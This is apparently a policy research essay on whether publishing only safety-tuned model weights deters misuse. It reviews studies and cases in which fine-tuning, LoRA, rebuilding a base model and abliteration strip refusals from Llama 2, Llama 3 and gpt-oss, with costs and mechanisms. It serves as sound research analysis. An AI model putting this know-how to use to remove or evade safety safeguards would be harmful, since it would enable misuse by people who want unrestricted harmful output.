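Their test had 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, which they took from the lists of uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got a 5, the most harmful score. This standard is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, so the percentages are not comparable with those of the other studies. The scores still don't show whether the answers were correct.

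| What the model was fine-tuned on | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% to 50.0% | 1.8% to 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% to 80.0% | 1.8% to 91.8% |
| 10 examples that stress obedience, with no harmful content | 0% to 72.1% | 0% to 87.3% |
| Ordinary text instructions, first set | 0.3% to 16.1% | 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Ordinary text instructions, second set | 0.6% to 12.1% | 4.5% to 23.9% |

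The last two rows cover fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Developers commonly use this kind of data to make a model more helpful, and Qi and colleagues followed Meta's guidelines when they used it on Llama 2. A third ordinary dataset, made for a model that also handles images, raised the Llama 2 figure from zero to 18.8 percent. A team that builds a homework helper on a chat model could therefore lose part of the model's safety training without noticing.

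This weakens the best reason for the narrow restriction, which is that publishing only tuned models protects careless developers from their own mistakes. The protection holds as long as they use the model unchanged. If they fine-tune it for their own product, as Meta encourages them to, they have to test its safety again. They would still be better off than with a base model, since most of the harmful instructions did not produce the most harmful kind of answer even after ordinary fine-tuning.

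Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's checks on training data stopped none of these experiments. Qi and colleagues told the company about their findings before publishing. They also tested a remedy that the operator of a fine-tuning service could impose on every customer, which is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Adding 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples reduced the share of answers rated most harmful from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. This remedy won't work for downloaded weights, because whoever fine-tunes them will leave the refusals out.

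### The cost of removal against the cost of training

Touvron and colleagues report that Meta used 1,720,320 GPU-hours to pretrain the 70B model. Gade and colleagues assume a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour when they estimate Meta's costs. At that price the comparison with Lermen and colleagues' $200 is:

- pretraining: 1,720,320 × $1.50 = $2,580,480
- removing the refusals: at most $200
- ratio: $2,580,480 ÷ $200 ≈ 12,900

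Removing the refusals from the largest model thus cost less than 1/12,900 of the cost of computing time for pretraining. For the 13B model, which took 368,640 GPU-hours to pretrain, the same calculation gives about 1/2,800. If Yang and colleagues' figure of one GPU-hour is right for that size, pretraining took nearly 370,000 times as many GPU-hours as removing the refusals. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the time needed fell further, from tens of GPU-hours in 2023 to minutes in 2024.

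These figures are rough because they leave out Meta's salaries, failed runs and data, as well as a summer of Gade's time. The difference between 10,000 and 15,000 therefore means little. But the ratio is so large that no plausible correction would change the conclusion that a person who could never afford to train a model like Llama 2 could easily afford to alter it.

This ratio compares the cost of making a model with the cost of changing one, so it shows how much a developer gives away by publishing any weights at all. People sometimes use it to argue against publishing base models in particular, but it doesn't support that argument, because anyone who downloads either the base or the chat version of Llama 2 avoids the cost of making it.

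### What follows for publication

If Meta had followed the narrow restriction in July 2023, every fine-tuning experiment on Llama 2 in these four papers could still have gone ahead unchanged. BadLlama would have lacked a comparison model tuned from the base, and Gade might have spent longer on his first method, but the chat models would still have lost their refusals. Withholding the Llama 2 base models would therefore have delayed access to models without refusals only briefly, if at all.

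A person who wanted such a model did not even need to spend $200. According to Gade and colleagues, developers had already published versions of Llama 2 and two other open models of the time, Vicuna and Falcon, without safeguards. Lermen and colleagues cite such models as one reason they thought their own work added little risk. They found that these models refused slightly more often than Lermen's own model but still answered the large majority of harmful prompts. Most were made from the base model, so a narrow restriction would have prevented those, but their makers could have started from the chat model with little extra trouble.

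These experiments provide very little evidence on whether publishing Llama 2 did any harm. No one compared what a person could do with an altered model to what the same person could do with a search engine and a library, and estimating marginal risk requires that comparison. Gade and colleagues expected the worst uses to be deception, harassment and disinformation. In their 2024 version, Lermen and colleagues describe the misuse risks from the models of the time as limited in scope, and base their warning on what later models might be able to do. They advise developers to test what fine-tuning can bring out of a model before publishing its weights, which is sensible for both base and tuned models.

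The experiments also cannot show that lasting safeguards are impossible. All the groups attacked models trained to refuse harmful requests, but Meta had apparently not tried to make its models' refusals survive further training.

### Was Meta trying to prevent this?

A reader who commented on a forum copy of *unRLHF* thought the exercise was unfair. The reader suspected that Meta's researchers would have said they didn't mean to stop people from modifying the model in harmful ways. In the reader's view, they wanted to give ordinary users a chat model that behaves well as delivered and let technical users change it as they liked, and had even published the base models to make this easier. The reader therefore found it odd to call such changes a failure, and would have preferred Gade to argue directly that Meta ought to guard against them.

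Gade replied that Meta had written at length about its safety training, and he cited the unsupported claim that the 34B model had failed the company's safety standard. His main and better reply was that people who decide about releases now had a figure for the cost. He had been fairly sure from the start that removing the refusals would work to some degree, but had not known what it would take. He added that anyone could have predicted that a base model can be trained to do anything, but that in his limited experience the model he had made from the chat version was more helpful than the one tuned from the base.

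The reader agreed that the cost was worth knowing but stood by the rest of the objection. If Meta only wanted the model to behave safely as released, everything it did makes sense, including never checking whether fine-tuning could remove its safeguards. Gade accepted the distinction and said he was trying to make it clear to people without a technical background.

The reader was almost certainly right about Meta's aims, but if anything this strengthens the case against the release. Safety fine-tuning is the only technical safeguard that users of public weights can't just leave out. If Meta never meant it to withstand modification, Meta published Llama 2 with no technical defence against people who deliberately misuse it. That may have been reasonable for a model of Llama 2's ability, but the decision has to be defended on those grounds, not on the quality of the safety training.

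Nathan Lambert, who had earlier suggested something close to the narrow restriction, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same research. In Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, he argued that safety training in published weights protects a company from liability but does little against malicious use. He thought Meta should keep making and publishing models with filters because it needs them for its own products and its cloud partners. If someone else fine-tunes the filters away, he thought that person and whoever hosts the resulting model should be responsible for it. He saw a bigger problem for OpenAI, which cannot pass on the responsibility because it both trains and serves its customers' altered models. He wrote that he no longer really cared whether open weights had a safety filter.

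Yang and colleagues also still favoured open release, but asked for better safeguards, such as filtering harmful text out of the training data. Lermen and colleagues opposed the open release of powerful models. None of them disputed that the refusals can be removed cheaply, but they disagreed about how much harm people would then do with the models. Lambert's view in particular is much easier to hold about a model that writes scam emails than about one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

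## Why does so little training undo safety fine-tuning?

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and safety fine-tuning mostly changes when the model uses them. Someone who removes the refusals from Llama 2-Chat therefore only has to reverse a fairly small adjustment and doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming. That is why less than $200 was enough in 2023. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies showing that core knowledge comes from pretraining, and adds that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Researchers have tested in several ways whether safety training really leaves that knowledge intact inside the network.

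### How small the change can be

LoRA, the method Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2-Chat, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains only a small correction BA, so the new weights are W + BA. If W has d rows and d columns, B is d by r and A is r by d, where r is much smaller than d. For d = 8,192 and r = 8, A and B together have 2 × 8,192 × 8 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.2 percent of the 67,108,864 in W.

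The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but the changes it can make are much more limited. A reduces the 8,192 numbers that enter the layer to 8, and B turns those 8 into an adjustment of 8,192 numbers. The add-on can therefore respond to only eight features of the input and push the output in only eight independent directions. This number is the rank of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), hypothesizing that adapting a model to a new task requires only a low-rank change. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose matrices have a d of 12,288.

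LoRA mainly saves memory. For every number that training adjusts, the computer has to store which direction to move it and some running averages, often at higher precision than the number itself. With LoRA, it stores these only for A and B. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file they saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas someone who can already run the model needs only slightly more hardware to alter it with LoRA.

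LoRA saves less computation. For each token, full fine-tuning takes about 3d² multiplications per matrix: d² to compute the output, d² to pass the error back through the matrix, and d² to work out how to change W. LoRA avoids the last of these and takes 2d² + 6dr. In the example above, that is 134.6 million multiplications, about 67 percent of the 201.3 million that full fine-tuning takes. LoRA helps to explain why one GPU was enough for the 70B model, but not why the training was so short, which depends on how much the model has to learn.

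According to rules of thumb from Thinking Machines, a network can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A hundred answers of 300 tokens each would therefore take at most about 30,000 bits to memorise, while the add-on in the example, which corrects a single matrix, could hold about 262,000. The add-on has far more room than it needs, though the comparison is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training.

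Other tasks require larger changes. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics and found that full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. They point out that the early evidence for low-rank changes came from tasks that are easy for modern models. Removing refusals also seems to be an easy task, and the reason must lie in how the model refuses.

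### Abilities under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, investigated whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only hides it. They used very small models because nobody can list everything a large language model can do and check what it has lost.

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count how often a letter occurs in a string, with far more practice on the letter a than on b. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could learn to count b's properly, or it could go on counting a's and add one. They call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability the model still has.

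The model learned the shortcut. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, the units that make up the network, it went back to counting a's and got worse at its new task. Even before the deletion, they could calculate the number of a's from the model's intermediate activity with a simple linear formula. They also built a version of the model from hand-written instructions instead of pretraining it, and saw that after gentle fine-tuning it still attended to the old letter.

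Counting letters is very different from refusing to help with a weapon, so they repeated the experiment with models that write short English stories. They fine-tuned six models to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The first fine-tuning did not work very well on four of the six, which still put twists in 31 to 69 percent of their stories afterward. The table shows the other two, which had fallen to the same level as the comparison model.

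| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model trained to stop | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second model trained to stop | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Model that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

These percentages are all rounded multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on very few stories, and the difference between 44 and 31 percent may be due to chance. The training loss is better evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written twists, and the comparison models' loss never got as low.

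The wrapper effect was weaker when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned more aggressively, which in some cases damaged the old ability, and none of their models had learned to refuse anything. But later work on real chat models supports their finding. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two safeguards that other researchers had designed specifically to survive fine-tuning, and concluded that even these leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

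The wrapper idea may also explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did in cases like the homework helper. If refusal is a thin layer over the model's other behavior, training for an unrelated purpose can disturb it by accident.

### The first few tokens

In chat models, much of safety fine-tuning seems to affect only the beginning of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2-Chat 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of harmful test instructions. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when they made its answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base model of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, the figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

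A base model has seen plenty of refusals in its pretraining text, and it knows how they usually go on. A developer can therefore make it look safe just by making a refusal the likely way to begin. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the answer's first token. If training pushes P(h₁ | x) to zero, the whole product is zero, even if the model would be certain to write the rest once it had written h₁.

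To find out whether real safety training works like this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the base and tuned models' predictions at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible next tokens of

p_tuned × log(p_tuned / p_base)

which is zero when the two models make the same prediction. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. So once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model's predictions were much closer to the base model's. When the researchers supplied more and more of a harmful answer themselves, the chat model's rate of harmful output went from near zero to over 50 percent.

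The usual methods unintentionally encourage safety training to be shallow. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

Safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, which also helps explain why fine-tuning removes it so quickly. The fine-tuning loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a chat model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a typical later word a probability of 0.5, the losses are about 6.9 and 0.7. Larger losses tend to change the weights more, so fine-tuning acts most strongly on the opening. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful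 examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested whether refusals depend on the opening of an answer by changing the fine-tuning objective to penalise large shifts in the model's predictions, with a much heavier penalty for the first five tokens. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the share of harmful answers to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent under the usual objective. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked nearly as well, although Llama 2's score on school mathematics rose to 37.4 instead of 41.7. This is the best evidence that refusals depend heavily on the opening, because protecting it preserved most of them.

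Training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer helps less against retraining than against users who supply the start of that answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 2.8 percent of cases, down from 42.1 percent. It also lost less of its safety in ordinary fine-tuning. But deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still break the deeper safeguard, even if the result was sometimes less bad than before, so shallowness can't be the whole explanation.

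Work since 2024 supports the finding but shows that it describes common training methods rather than language models in general. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the model's internal state after inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even though its internal state contains the information that the answer is harmful, because safety training mostly connects that information to behavior at the start of an answer.

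Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal also depends on a very small part of a model's internal activity, and Kuo and colleagues confirmed this in 2026 for models from three developers. This dependence was less of a weakness in models with one of the two special safeguards, so better training may be able to reduce it.

### The attacker needs only one change that works

Let W now stand for all the published weights and Δ for any change to them that someone has the resources to make. The developer wants every model with weights W + Δ either to refuse harmful requests or to be useless, but the attacker needs only one Δ that produces a working model that complies. At least one exists, because the tuned weights are the base weights plus a change, and subtracting that change would bring back a model with no refusal training. The attacker could also use any other Δ that produces a working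 model that complies.

The developer also can't revise a safeguard after publication, while attackers can study it and test different changes in private. Because attackers can share whatever works, a safeguard has to withstand the most skilled person who tries to remove it.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service could, for example, apply the penalty on the first five tokens to every customer's training, and Qi and colleagues recommend that such companies consider it. But someone who has downloaded the weights will train without it. The two safeguards that Kuo and colleagues tested are part of the weights and were designed to withstand further training, but simpler methods that involve no training got past them.

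Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous enough. For Llama 2, $200 was enough. A safeguard that cost $100,000 to remove would still stop most of the people who can afford $200, at least until someone paid and shared the resulting model.

### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

This explains how a little training can uncover what a model learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that equally little can add what the model never learned. A chat model that refuses a question about virology may still contain the knowledge its base model would have used to answer. If a model saw no virology in pretraining, removing its refusals would only make it guess.

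Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on up to 20 billion tokens of computer code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The best LoRA version solved 22.4 percent of a set of programming problems, and the fully fine-tuned version solved 26.3 percent. LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion. The gap was wider in mathematics, at 20.3 against 29.3 percent. But when they trained on a general mixture of instructions and conversations, even a small LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. An add-on too small to absorb a large body of new material can still change how a model responds.

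This limit depends on the size of the LoRA add-on. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that LoRA with a high enough rank did as well as full training at giving a small model, with 1 billion weights, new knowledge from after its original cutoff. Thinking Machines likewise found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learns less efficiently once the training data contain more than the add-on can hold. With a larger add-on, the main obstacle to teaching new knowledge is probably the training data. A model can learn to stop refusing from a hundred examples because it already knows the answers to requests it has never seen in training, whereas training it on a hundred facts about virology teaches it little more than those facts.

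The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested models pretrained on text from which material related to biological threats had been removed. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, whereas other safeguards for open models usually fail within several hundred steps. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in pretraining, so the computing would not be expensive. Restoring the missing knowledge would also require a large collection of text on that specific subject, while getting around a refusal does not.

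Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that leaving an entire field of science out of the training data can make a model durably ignorant of it, but that filtering does not make simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, similarly durable.

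## If only the tuned model is published, is the base model still withheld?

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two tuned models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and withheld their base models, as a narrow restriction would require. The models have about 117 and 21 billion parameters. Within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had trained the smaller one to behave much like a base model again and put the result online. Anyone can download this model, which resembles the base model that OpenAI still keeps private.

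### From chatbot back to plain text

These were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company tuned them much as it had tuned its hosted model o4-mini, with example answers followed by a large amount of reinforcement learning. That is probably much more tuning than Llama 2-Chat got, so gpt-oss was a fairly demanding test of whether someone could undo the tuning.

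Morris first tried to bring back the base behavior with clever prompts, and failed. VentureBeat (2025) reports that he changed his approach after talking to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in the weights, a very small change to them might be enough to restore the base behavior. Morris used LoRA to train 60,162,048 added parameters, about 0.3 percent of the model's total, on roughly 20,000 ordinary web documents. The training took four days on eight GPUs. He then merged the addition into the weights so people could run the result as a complete model, and published it under a licence that allows commercial use.

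On the download page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris (writing as jxm) calls the model a research prototype and warns that OpenAI has nothing to do with it. When he entered "What is the capital of France?", the model continued with more quiz questions, including ones about the president of Peru and the largest desert in the world. GPT-3 had done much the same when someone asked it for a story about a frog. Given the first line of "Jabberwocky", Morris's model got the next two lines right and then began inventing its own nonsense words.

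The new model also complied with requests that OpenAI's version would refuse, including some about weapons and crime. In short tests, Morris got it to reproduce passages from copyrighted books word for word in three of the six cases he tried. The tuning had made this memorised text hard to reach but had not erased it.

### How close is the copy?

When he announced the model, Morris wrote that "we basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". After people objected, he made the narrower claim that he had recovered, with some error, the base model's "distribution" (the probabilities it gives to possible continuations of a text), but not its weights. Most of the weights in Morris's model are still the ones OpenAI tuned, but two models can make nearly the same predictions with different weights, so the narrower claim could be true.

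Nobody outside OpenAI can check how large the error is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be a natural measure, but calculating it requires predictions from both models, and only OpenAI has the original. An outsider could test how well Morris's model predicts web pages outside its training data, but two models can score equally well on that test and still contain different information about virology or French grammar.

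There is also reason to expect Morris's model to differ somewhat from OpenAI's base model, because the training data differed. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens with a focus on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Morris trained on a general sample of the web, which pulled the model towards predicting typical web pages, not quite the mix OpenAI's base model would have learned to predict. He tried to avoid teaching the model anything new, and 20,000 documents are too few to teach it much, but they could easily change its style and its guesses about what kind of document it is reading.

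Some of OpenAI's tuning remains in Morris's model. Morris found that if a user sets out the text as a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot again. It can also still do reasoning tasks in the original chat format, though less well than before. One commenter's explanation was that the tuning had taught gpt-oss how an assistant talks and also to treat every text as part of a conversation with one. Morris's training seems to have removed the second behavior and left the first mostly intact. This fits the wrapper experiments of Jain and colleagues, in which a small change hid an ability without deleting it, though here the hidden ability is acting as a chatbot.

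A harder objection is that there may have been less to recover than Morris assumed. Some early users thought the tuning had badly damaged gpt-oss's general abilities. One found that the released model produced gibberish or chatbot-like text when given the opening of an ordinary document, and expected the lost abilities to be unusually hard to restore with further training. Morris's samples show that a little training can restore fluent text, but he published no scores on standard tests to show whether the model also regained knowledge or skill.

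Other critics blamed the pretraining. VentureBeat quotes kalomaze, a researcher at Prime Intellect, who thought the larger gpt-oss had less knowledge of the world than a good 32-billion-parameter model, probably because OpenAI had pretrained it mostly on text generated by other models. The developer Kyle Corbitt also suspected synthetic data and called the models "extremely spiky", very good at some tasks and bad at the rest. If they are right, OpenAI's base model has the same gaps, and a perfect copy would have them too. If the tuning did the damage, the original base model is better than Morris's version in ways that nobody outside OpenAI can measure. Comparing the base model with the tuned one would settle the question quickly, but a narrow restriction prevents outsiders from doing so.

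A better test would start from a tuned model whose base model is public, and compare the rebuilt base model with the real one. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try his method on tuned models like those from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. That would allow the comparison wherever Qwen has also released the base model. Until someone reports such a result, the evidence supports only the claim that a person with some skill can turn a tuned model into one that writes like a base model and answers many requests that the tuned model refused.

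### What rebuilding costs, and who would bother

Morris's final training run used eight GPUs for four days, or 768 GPU-hours. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train and gpt-oss-20b almost ten times fewer, so a little over 210,000. Ignoring a small difference between the chips, Morris used less than 0.4 percent of the computing time it took to train gpt-oss-20b. Assuming a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, his run would have cost about $2,300.

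That is cheap compared with building the model, but it is more than ten times what Lermen and colleagues spent to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a much larger model. Making a model write like the web again takes more work than making it stop refusing. The result is also less convenient for anyone who wants instructions followed, so a person who wants help with a crime has no reason to use Morris's method.

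In 2023, Pranav Gade tried and failed to return Alpaca to base behavior. He could get relevant output from his copy only by phrasing a request as the beginning of a document, which Gade and colleagues mention as a drawback of base models in general.

One poor result on a small model in 2023 and a fairly good one on a larger model in 2025 don't establish a trend, since the methods and budgets differed. The motives are more informative. Gade wanted to find out how easily someone could misuse a published model, and he abandoned base behavior as soon as he had a better option. Morris kept pursuing it because he wanted natural text, which interests researchers who study memorisation or the effects of tuning. Rebuilding a base model is therefore mainly useful to people the restrictions aren't meant to stop.

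### Four ways to publish a model

A developer can publish both the base and the tuned weights, only one of them, or neither. To compare these options, let c_tuned be the cost of making an unrestricted model from the tuned weights and c_base the cost of making one from the base weights. If the developer publishes both, a misuser takes the cheaper route and pays

min(c_tuned, c_base).

Under a narrow restriction, the misuser pays c_tuned. Withholding the base model therefore adds

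c_tuned − min(c_tuned, c_base)

to the misuser's costs, which is zero unless the base route is the cheaper one.

For the largest Llama 2 model, c_tuned was less than $200 in 2023. Nobody in these experiments reported the cost of training the base model to follow instructions instead, but the figures for Llama 2 allow a rough estimate. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, pretraining the 70B model on 2 trillion tokens cost about $2.58 million, or $1.29 per million tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions by example. If each example has 500 tokens and training goes through the full set ten times, the total is 65 million tokens, which would cost about $84 at the same rate. A small team would use its hardware less efficiently than Meta and would probably need several attempts, so a few hundred dollars is more realistic. The team would also need a good set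 of examples, but many are public.

The two routes therefore cost about the same in computing time, and a hobbyist could afford either. The tuned route takes less work, and BadLlama complied more often than the comparison model tuned from the base. The table shows the consequences for each way of publishing. The costs cover computing time on a model like the largest Llama 2, but not labour.

| What the developer publishes | What a misuser with some skill has to do | Rough cost | What an unskilled person can download once others have done the work |
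|---|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned models | Train the refusals out of the tuned model, or tune the base model without any | Under $200, or a few hundred dollars | Unrestricted models made from either one, and the base model itself |
| Tuned model only (the narrow restriction) | Train the refusals out of the tuned model | Under $200 | Unrestricted models made from the tuned one, and perhaps a rebuilt base model |
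| Base model only | Tune it to follow instructions, without teaching it to refuse | A few hundred dollars | Unrestricted models made from the base one |
| Neither (the broad restriction) | Get past the hosted model's safeguards, steal the weights, use another developer's open model, or train a new one | From almost nothing for another open model to about $2.6 million for training one | Nothing made from this model unless the weights leak, but models from other developers |

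The first three rows are nearly the same for a misuser. The last column matters most, because once one person has altered the model, everyone else can use the result. Altered copies appear quickly. The page for gpt-oss-20b-base listed 125 fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, though most of them presumably had nothing to do with refusals. It also listed three compressed copies of Morris's model that other people had made. Those copies matter because his version takes up about 42 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 20.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI had compressed the original to about 14 gigabytes so that it would run on an ordinary computer.

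The third row is a useful check on the argument. A developer that published only the base model and withheld the chatbot would make a misuser do slightly more work than a developer that followed the narrow restriction. Nobody proposes this as a safety measure, and it would add little protection.

### What is left of the narrow restriction

Withholding only the base model doesn't keep unrestricted models from people who want to misuse them, because removing the safety tuning from the published model is at least as easy as starting from the base model. Some base behavior can also be recovered from a tuned model, as gpt-oss shows, though anyone who needs the original base model still can't get it.

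The people who need the original are mostly researchers, so withholding it hinders them more than the people the restriction is aimed at. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Nathan Lambert wrote that anyone following the field would have expected OpenAI to keep the base models, but that this "matters substantially for researchers". He thought the company could earn their goodwill by taking more risk and publishing models that are easier to modify, such as these base models. Morris's version is a poor substitute in a study like West and Potts's, which compared models before and after tuning, because a researcher could not tell whether a difference came from OpenAI's tuning or from Morris's attempt to undo it.

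OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Morris's training could not put this back, because ordinary web documents contain very little of it. The filtering would have protected the base model equally well if OpenAI had published it. The company's tests of how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become after hostile fine-tuning also depended little on withholding the base model, because they had to assume that attackers would remove the refusals.

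The best remaining argument for publishing only the tuned model is that people get a safer model by default. Someone who downloads gpt-oss from OpenAI gets a model that refuses harmful requests. To get one that behaves like a base model, they have to go to someone else's page and past a warning. This prevents some careless mistakes, though a plain warning on a published base model would probably prevent most of them too.

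Publishing only the tuned model also makes responsibility clearer. If someone uses gpt-oss-20b-base for harm, OpenAI can point out that it published a model with refusals and that another person removed them, which may matter in court or in the press. But OpenAI wrote in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and that it would then have no way to revoke access, so it can hardly claim to be surprised when someone does. Shifting responsibility to the person who alters a model also does little to protect the public if that person is anonymous or could never pay for the damage, and neither he nor OpenAI can recall the copies.

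Anyone who wanted a base model of gpt-oss-20b had to wait nearly two weeks while Morris produced one, probably for a few thousand dollars. The restriction added no delay or expense for someone who only wanted to remove the refusals, since the tuned weights were available from the first day.

This assumes that refusals are cheap to train out. If a developer could build refusals that cost $100,000 to remove, c_tuned would be $100,000 and c_base would still be a few hundred dollars. Publishing the base model would then remove nearly all the protection, and withholding that model would be well worth the harm to research.

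## Have safeguards in published models become harder to remove since 2023?

Refusals have become much easier to remove since 2023. Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but the best-known of these safeguards did badly when other researchers tested them. Pretraining data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, has held up much better. It also protects a base model as well as a tuned one, which weakens the case for withholding base models.

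### The falling cost of removal

In July 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed the refusals from Llama 3, Meta's successor to Llama 2. *Badllama 3* reports that standard fine-tuning took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents for the 8B model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70B model. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. Volkov's method also worked on the 8B model in half an hour on a free cloud service.

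The year before, Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 on a Llama 2 model of the same size. Both figures are upper limits, so their 80-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide to how far the cost fell. Volkov's costs also exclude the training examples, which he took from the earlier BadLlama projects. A model that wrote gibberish would score well on his measure, as it would on the earlier refusal counts, but the answers looked reasonable to him, and the altered models scored only slightly lower on exam-style tests.

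Volkov attributes the fall to better algorithms. People developed most of them to make ordinary fine-tuning faster and cheaper, and a developer can hardly keep them from attackers when everyone who adapts a model for honest reasons uses them too. Meta had hundreds of people rate answers for its safety training, but this didn't make the refusals expensive to remove. That fits the earlier finding that a little training can undo refusals because the model still has the underlying abilities.

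### Thousands of altered models

By 2026 people could remove a model's safeguards without knowing how to train one. Financial Times journalists used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

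Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior employee at a leading lab and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He exaggerates how hard it was, since Pranav Gade did it during a summer programme in 2023. But Gade had to set up the training and assemble examples, which users of the new program don't have to do.

In 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed over 6,000 models altered by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliteration edits a model's weights directly instead of training them further. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

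Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program that the journalists used, claims that people have made more than 3,500 models with it and that others have downloaded those models 13 million times. The Irish Times does not report an independent check of these figures. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download several models, or the same one repeatedly. The count on Hugging Face can also include several versions of one original, and there are more open models to alter than there were in 2024, so the tenfold rise doesn't mean that ten times as many people use such models. The rise doesn't show how much harm they do either, because they run on people's own computers, where nobody can monitor the requests.

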